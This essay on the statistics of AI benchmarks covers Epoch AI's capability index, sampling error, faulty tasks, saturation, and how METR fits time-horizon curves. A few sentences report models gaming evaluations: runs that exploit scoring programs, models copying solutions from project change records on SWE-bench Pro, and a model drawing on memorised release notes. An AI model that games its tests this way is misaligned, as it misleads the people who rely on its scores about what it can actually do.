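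*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100% by checking how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%. Although they predict almost equally well, they imply different gaps in ability. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% takes about as much extra ability as going from 95% to 98%, while on the straight line it takes more than seven times as much.

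The critic grants that this hardly changes the long-term trend. Replacing every index value with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals, so a chart of several years of progress would look much the same. But the relative size of small gaps, such as those between successive versions of a model, can change, and these are usually the gaps people want to interpret.

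Better data would not give the ability scale a unit that measures how much better one model is than another. If every benchmark had the same slope, the one-parameter model would apply, and a unit of ability would have a definite meaning in odds, as an Elo point does, but only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Doubling a model's odds on a mathematics test does not show that it has become twice as good at mathematics, any more than a pupil with six right answers out of ten is 50% better than one with four. Letting each benchmark have a curve of its own shape would avoid questionable assumptions, but the data would then determine only the order of the models' abilities.

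The other half of the objection is that designers want benchmarks that separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. The critic estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. On a steep benchmark, scores rise quickly even when models improve at a constant rate. Epoch AI's equation can separate steep benchmarks from fast progress, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, shifted and stretched. The newer tests also lean toward mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills developers were training their models for, so the measure of "general" capability may have shifted toward what the newest models do best.

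Educational testers face a similar difficulty when they combine tests for different school years into one scale of pupils' progress. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they get older. Testers also often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Epoch AI has a few dozen benchmarks and a couple of hundred models.

### Epoch AI's case for the scale

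Epoch AI calls its scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that equal rises in the index correspond to equal changes in other quantities. When the index was launched, for example, five more points went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete. Epoch AI calls index values meaningless on their own but treats changes in the trend as meaningful, so if the index starts rising twice as fast, capabilities are supposed to be improving faster.

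"Impressive" is hard to test, and the little evidence available doesn't support the claim much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, but notes that many people found the second step less impressive. It suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable because few scores exist for them. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't use people's impressions to support the scale if we discount them whenever they disagree with it.

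The better evidence is that different measures show progress speeding up at about the same time. In the original data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI later found that growth in the index sped up by 90%, also in April 2024. It compared this with growth in the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which sped up by 40% in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time.

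Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared four measures: the index, the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built only from mathematics problems, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. To avoid overfitting, the researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier data and checked which best predicted the later results. For the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

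Three of the four results match, but they are less independent than they look. The mathematics index draws largely on benchmarks that are also in the general index, and it uses the same logistic link. The time horizon has its own tasks, which makes it better corroboration, but it also comes from a logistic fit. Epoch AI itself notes that all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained much for those conditions. That could explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration, but so could its data, which cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

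The detection method used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also produces false positives. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The speed-up in the real data was 1.95, just short of the researchers' threshold of two. The April date is a little awkward as well, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models only in September 2024.

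Other checks supported the index. Refitting the model 100 times on random selections of benchmarks gave a typical pace of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all of them. Capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers advertise were only 0.12 units higher than estimates from those they don't, a difference that could be due to chance. So the result doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But the full collection leans toward mathematics and programming, so most random selections from it will too, and all these refits used the logistic curve.

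Progress did speed up in 2024, at least on the kinds of tasks that developers were training for. The critic's alternative explanation, that steeper and more reasoning-heavy benchmarks produced much of the bend in the trend, also fits the data, but the critic admits that the case for it is far from conclusive. The index can't show whether AI capability in general is growing twice as fast. A scale that counted every unit above GPT-4's level as half a unit would fit the same scores if the benchmark curves were bent to match, and it would show much steadier progress.

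The dispute over whether the ability scale's units are "real" does not always matter for turning scores into probabilities. Stretching the scale and bending the curves to match leaves every predicted benchmark score unchanged. The fitted curve can therefore be used to predict a model's score on a benchmark that many similar models have already taken, whether or not its units are real.

The choice of curve matters once a prediction leaves the range of the data. Suppose the models that scored 70% and 76% are given harder work, and the weaker one succeeds only 10% of the time. With the slope unchanged, the logistic curve gives the better model 13%, and the straight line gives it 16%. Both curves fit the original two scores exactly, but the straight line predicts a lead of 6 points instead of 3. Only results from the harder work can show which prediction is closer.

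## Score gaps near the floor and the ceiling

Going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04 to a model's log-odds, while going from 95% to 96% adds 0.23 and going from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, adds 0.70. A model that improves from 1% to 2% also gains 0.70, by doubling its successes.

Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 requests a month that are just like the benchmark's tasks. One more point means 100 fewer failures, whether the score rises from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%. On other tasks, the second gain may be worth more, because it is a log-odds advantage of 0.70 rather than 0.04. If these advantages carry over to tasks on which the weaker model succeeds half the time, the first gain raises the success rate to 51% and the second raises it to 67%. Gaps near the ceiling could therefore be very valuable, but they are also the hardest to measure.

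### Sampling error

Suppose a benchmark's n tasks are an independent random sample of all tasks of that kind, and a model's true success rate on them is p. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the score then has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and about 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of p. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the standard error in log-odds is

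√(p(1−p)/n) × 1/(p(1−p)) = 1/√(n·p·(1−p))

For a benchmark of 500 tasks, this gives:

| True success rate (%) | Expected failures | Standard error (points) | Standard error (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 95 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 99 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

On a 500-task benchmark, as the score rises from 50% to 99%, its standard error shrinks in percentage points but grows fivefold in log-odds, because the estimate at 99% depends on only about five failures. With so few failures, the standard error formula is only a rough approximation. A model that fails five of the 500 tasks could plausibly have a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

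The error on a gap depends on whether both models attempted the same tasks. If they had separate samples, one would add the squares of the two standard errors and take the square root. For scores of 70% and 76% on 500 tasks each, that gives 2.8 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. But if both models attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels out in the difference. Let b be the share of tasks that only the better model solves and c the share that only the weaker one solves. The standard error of the gap is then

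√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

If b is 11% and c is 5%, which is roughly the overlap among leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval narrows to between 2.5 and 9.5 points.

Whether a lead is distinguishable from luck can depend on how many tasks only one of the two models completed. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 6.1 points on the 280 programming chains. The 95% interval for that lead is −1.9 to 14 points when calculated from the scores alone, and 0.7 to 11.4 points when the calculation also accounts for how many chains only one model completed.

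Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired error of a gap is about as large as the error of a single score. In paired comparisons, the models' randomness between runs usually contributes more error than the choice of tasks, and averaging several runs reduces the error from randomness. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% have to be 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

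Pairing can't add information that the tasks don't provide, though. Suppose one model fails ten of 500 tasks and another fails only five of those ten, so they score 98% and 99% with the greatest possible overlap in failures. If the models were equally good, the five tasks on which they differ would still all favor the same model one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all come up the same.

Related tasks make the standard error larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. SWE-bench draws on just 12 software projects,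 so its 500 verified tasks probably also carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. Published error bars often leave out such effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Lucky guesses and faulty tasks

On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the average score from random guessing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives early scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test in this format. If the models guessed at random on every question they couldn't answer, they could answer about 10% and 25% of the questions. Correcting for guesses in this way more than doubles the gap between them, from 0.49 to 1.12 in log-odds.

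Guessing also makes a test less precise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calculates this loss for tests in which people can pass some items just by using AI, but the same mathematics applies to guessing. If a share c of attempts that would otherwise fail succeeds by guessing, the test needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items to be as precise as one without guessing. This ratio holds where ability matches the items' difficulty. For c = 25%, it is 1.7.

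Faulty tasks have a similar effect at the top of the scale. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee estimates that the highest score a model can reach without cheating is around 93%. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, and the newer GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. GPT-4.1's shortfall from a perfect score is 13% smaller than GPT-4o's, but its shortfall from a ceiling of 93.5% is 31% smaller.

MMLU is not unusually error-prone. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong, and notes that errors in the answer key cap scores on ArabicMMLU at about 96%. Very hard benchmarks can be worse, perhaps because few people can check the answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports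 that correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been wrong.

Tests in programming benchmarks can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible. For example, one task's tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.

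OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit, classes 15 to 24% as unsolvable. Yet the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work. Copying and memory may explain other passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed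 knowledge of the software's later release notes.

The share of faulty tasks therefore doesn't give a reliable ceiling, and the correction for MMLU works only if models get no credit on the faulty questions. Audits tend to start from tasks that models fail, so they are better at finding good answers marked wrong than bad answers marked right. The audit in *Jais 3*, for instance, could not detect a defect in a question if all the selected models' answers were marked correct. Statistical screening can help reviewers decide which questions to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used models' answer patterns to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of those flagged were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

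Even when the remaining tasks are sound, they may differ from the ones models already solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The log-odds gap between 96% and 98% is 0.71, but on this test it may mostly reflect how well models read images, so a company that works only with text may not get the same advantage from the higher-scoring model.

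### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the exam as a "legacy" evaluation, along with MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA Diamond.

For the broadest study of saturation so far, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models are close to its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. If the best models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the field again. Their saturation index depends on the gap between the first and fifth models:

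index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index of 1 means the five best models are tied. The researchers found an index of at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. The share of benchmarks that were saturated was 43% among those up to two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, although the trend with age could be due to chance.

The figure of 29 depends on an unusual standard error, which the researchers calculate using the square root of the number of tasks so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results. A benchmark of 500 tasks therefore counts as having only 22. With scores around 90%, it would count as saturated even if the first and fifth models were five points apart, which is more than two and a half ordinary standard errors. When the researchers used the full number of tasks, more than four-fifths of the benchmarks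 moved to a different one of the five categories, though their order changed little. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated at lower scores rather than saturated. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, as expected given their smaller sampling error. Keeping test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, which is too few to conclude much.

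### A sensor with a limited range

Ihle and Bynke, in *A benchmark is a sensor*, compare a benchmark to a measuring instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range. Below that range, nearly all the tasks are too hard, and above it, nearly all are too easy, so models of quite different ability get almost the same score. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, making them all about equally hard gives precise measurements in a narrow range. Varying their difficulty covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level.

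Ihle and Bynke calculate how precisely a benchmark score determines a model's value on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate the benchmark's noise from how far actual scores lie from its fitted curve, then divide by the curve's slope at a given score to get the uncertainty in capability. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4.

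They caution that this calculation assumes the same noise at every score, whereas real scores tend to vary less near the ends. Under that assumption, the uncertainty rises from 0.75 at 50% to 4 at 95% entirely because the curve is 5.3 times flatter at 95%. If the noise shrank toward the ceiling as sampling error does, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7, still more than twice as large as at 50%.

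Large differences between models may not show up on a benchmark that is too easy or too hard for them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are only 1.5 points apart on MMLU, but on the mathematics problems of OTIS Mock AIME, Epoch AI reports 6% for GPT-4o and 38% for GPT-4.1. Some of that gap is specific to mathematics, so MMLU might not have shown all of it even with harder questions. At the floor, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 both have a rounded score of 0% on FrontierMath, although Mistral Medium 3 solved 32% of the OTIS problems, compared with GPT-4o's 6%.

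### When smooth progress looks sudden

A model that improves steadily can stay at the floor of a benchmark for a long time, then seem to learn the task all at once. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains as abilities missing in smaller models that appear suddenly beyond a certain size or amount of computing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

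Suppose a grader accepts a ten-symbol answer only if every symbol is right. If the model's chance of getting each symbol right rises from 50% to 80%, then to 90% and 95%, its chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11%, then to 35% and 60%, assuming the errors are independent. A metric that gives credit for each symbol would show gradual progress.

Mixing tasks can also create an apparent jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a total score can look flat while a model improves on hard examples and gets worse on easy ones, and then rise suddenly.

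The scoring explanation does not cover every case. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, repeated the analysis with continuous measures, including the Brier score and the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. They used MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, to test models at different points in training. With every measure, performance started to improve only after the training loss, the model's error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that metrics explain only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. These findings don't really contradict Schaeffer and his colleagues, who acknowledged that some genuine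 discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter to a buyer. If a program is useless until every part works, the buyer needs to know the chance that all the parts work, even if that chance rises sharply while each part improves slowly. Partial credit is more helpful for forecasting because it can reveal progress while the strict score is still near zero.

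### Uses for a saturated benchmark

A score near the ceiling still puts an upper bound on a model's failure rate on tasks like those in the benchmark. If a model passes all 500 tasks, its failure rate on such tasks is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, provided the grader is sound and the model hasn't memorized the answers. A company whose work closely resembles the tasks may not need to know more than this. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, since models may have mastered what a valid benchmark measures.

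A saturated benchmark is also good for detecting when a model gets worse. If a new version drops from 99% to 95% on 500 tasks, it fails about 25 of them instead of 5, which would almost never happen by chance. Stricter scoring can also move top scores away from the ceiling. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on variants of each question.

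Results on the hardest tasks can be informative even when the overall estimate is imprecise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) discusses METR's nearly saturated set of software tasks, on which the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Partly because of these results, Cotra concluded that a forecast made less than two months earlier was already much too conservative.

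## Success probability as a function of task length

METR's curves for task success are the closest existing counterpart to a chess engine's curve, which converts a number describing one position into a chance of winning. Most benchmarks have no comparable number for a single task, but METR's tasks have one, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. For each model, METR fits a curve that converts this time into a chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

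### Timing people, then running models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

METR measures a task's length by timing hired professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models and are asked to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. If nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate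 or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults.

Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program and rescore them. For each model, METR fits this curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

The parameter a is higher for more capable models. The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. A 50% chance of success means log-odds of zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). An 80% chance means log-odds of 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b).

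Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. Models usually finish much faster when they succeed. The curve gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task picked at random, but the chance varies between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who has already seen the model fail on a particular task should expect a much lower chance of success on it.

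### Time Horizon 1.1 and the November 2026 update

The original analysis covered models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at a similar pace but were roughly five times shorter. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. The same models came out somewhat differently on the new set:

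| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks (minutes) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

METR attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to chance. Nearly all the new estimates lie within the old ones' confidence intervals, but the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The choice of tasks therefore affects the apparent pace of progress as well as the level.

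The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR replaced the task set again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's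 Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

The open-ended tasks test judgment that matters for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if METR can rate work as borderline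 without considering it useful. Either way, a model that can complete a programming task that takes a person a week may be unable to design a good evaluation, even if a person could design one in much less time. The week-long horizon applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Reading probabilities off one curve

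Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, and over those three doublings the log-odds fall from 1.386 to zero. The slope b is therefore 1.386/3, or 0.462, and the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.462 × log2(8/t)))

A four-hour task is one doubling below the 50% horizon, so its log-odds of success are 0.462, which is a 61% chance. The chance is 72% for a two-hour task and 39% for a 16-hour task.

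The curve is quite flat, so high reliability requires very short tasks. On this curve, a model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks has a 90% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 18 minutes (log-odds of 2.197, or 4.8 doublings below eight hours). It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person 29 seconds (log-odds of 4.595, or almost ten doublings below eight hours).

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that one fatal mistake anywhere ruins it, and that the risk of such a mistake is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. Success then declines with length in the same way as a radioactive substance decays with time:

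p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the model has an 8.3% risk of failing in each hour's worth of work. This curve has no separate slope parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate.

| Chance of success (%) | Longest task on METR's curve | Longest task at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80 | 1 hour | 2.6 hours |
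| 90 | 18 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 95 | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99 | 29 seconds | 7 minutes |

If both curves have the same 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a horizon 2.6 times as long as METR's curve at 80% reliability and 14 times as long at 99%. For long tasks, METR's curve gives the higher probability of success. For a 32-hour task, it gives 28%, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

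### Which shape fits better

At a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of roughly five. For Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, the logistic fit gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. Measured success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate.

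In a March note, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard curve (METR, 2026). He left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the left-out results. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted them best. Giving each model its own slope, as METR had done, was slightly worse because the slopes were too noisy to be worth estimating separately.

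A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, did about as well as METR's standard curve. It contains Ord's model as a special case:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The risk of failure per hour is constant when k is 1. When k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start of a task and declines as the task goes on. Barry didn't test k = 1 separately, but the horizons in his note imply a k of about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 0.66 after a correction for errors in the human times.

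Individual tasks could still have a constant failure rate, as Ord suggests. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the average success rate over easy and hard tasks declines more slowly than the curve for any one of them. A model may fail the hard tasks almost immediately and have little trouble with the easy ones, however long they are. But the logistic curve with a shared slope better predicts success on the next task drawn from METR's set.

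The 99% figure is still untrustworthy because it depends heavily on the choice of curve. With a Weibull curve through the example's two points (50% at eight hours and 80% at one hour), the 99% horizon is 12 seconds. It is 29 seconds with the logistic curve and seven minutes with a constant failure rate. Two of these curves predict held-out results about equally well, and there is little reliable data to support any of them near 99%, because the few failures on very short tasks may come from broken tasks or quirks of the model.

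In a note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, January 2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. If a model passes all 300, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and a smaller set couldn't establish this even with a perfect score. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

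Even the 80% horizon depends partly on tasks where the model's success rate is far from 80%. METR's curve has only two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon, although the model hasn't become worse at anything. Failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

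### From 2 to 30 minutes, length hardly matters

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They started from the logistic curve with a shared slope, which had done best in Barry's comparison, and replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

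log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2(human time))

The function f maps the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. It is the same for every model, and it can be nonlinear but never decreases.

Over most of the range, f was close to a straight line, as METR assumes. But it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the models found half-hour tasks hardly more difficult than tasks of a few minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase. When a model's horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes, its probability of success increases little at any task length.

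The researchers also fitted a more elaborate version in which each task has its own difficulty, tasks in the same family tend to be hard or easy together, and repeated runs on one task are correlated. Of the sets of runs by one model on one task, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given the length of the task. Six runs of one model on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six tasks.

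To check that the extra flexibility wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with the Brier score and three other measures, each under three ways of weighting the tasks. Both of their statistical models outperformed the baseline on all twelve combinations. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and for most individual AI models the gain could be due to chance. For the strongest AI models, the three curves are almost the same.

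METR's simple curve is therefore good enough for current models, at least on tasks within the range of Time Horizon 1.1. The finding matters more for the November update, which extends the scale to much longer tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the straight line to continue. Difficulty might level off again somewhere between a day and a month, and horizons would then rise sharply without much improvement in the models. Difficulty could also increase more steeply with task length, in which case real improvement would hardly lengthen the horizons.

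### Equal length, unequal difficulty

The statistician Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. His argument depends on a distinction between a task of typical difficulty for its length and a randomly chosen task of that length.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task of typical difficulty, which is log-odds of 1.386. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier than the typical one by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2. The model succeeds on 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones, an average of 66%. The harder tasks lower the average by more than the easier ones raise it, because success can't go above 100%. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon is unaffected.

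Users mostly need the average success rate across tasks of a given length, since they don't know in advance whether a task is unusually hard for its length. Moss fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he got an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

People who work on METR's estimates replied that its method fits the curve to the results of all tasks together, including hard ones, rather than computing a typical difficulty, so the slope already reflects the variation in difficulty. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR's figure was about typical tasks, although he doubted that it was quite the average either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that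 Moss had mistaken errors in the estimates of human completion times for real differences in difficulty, because Moss's estimate of the spread included the tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions.

Two later results are also evidence against the factor of ten. One of the alternatives Barry tried for Claude Opus 4.6 was a local average of the success rates, which assumes no particular curve. It crossed 80% at about 67 minutes, compared with 70 for the logistic fit. Nguyen and Fithian's elaborate version averages over easy and hard tasks, as Moss recommends, but for the strongest models its curve is nearly the same as METR's simple one. METR's 80% horizons could easily be off by a factor of two, but a tenfold overstatement looks unlikely.

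Moss's other point is more convincing. Four different growth trends fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 with steady exponential growth, or in November 2027 with accelerating growth.

### How long does the task take a person?

All these curves treat the human time as known, but people's times vary a lot. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. Some of the errors are obvious. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten. The model with the eight-hour horizon would therefore have a predicted success rate of 37% on the easy version and 46% on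 the hard one.

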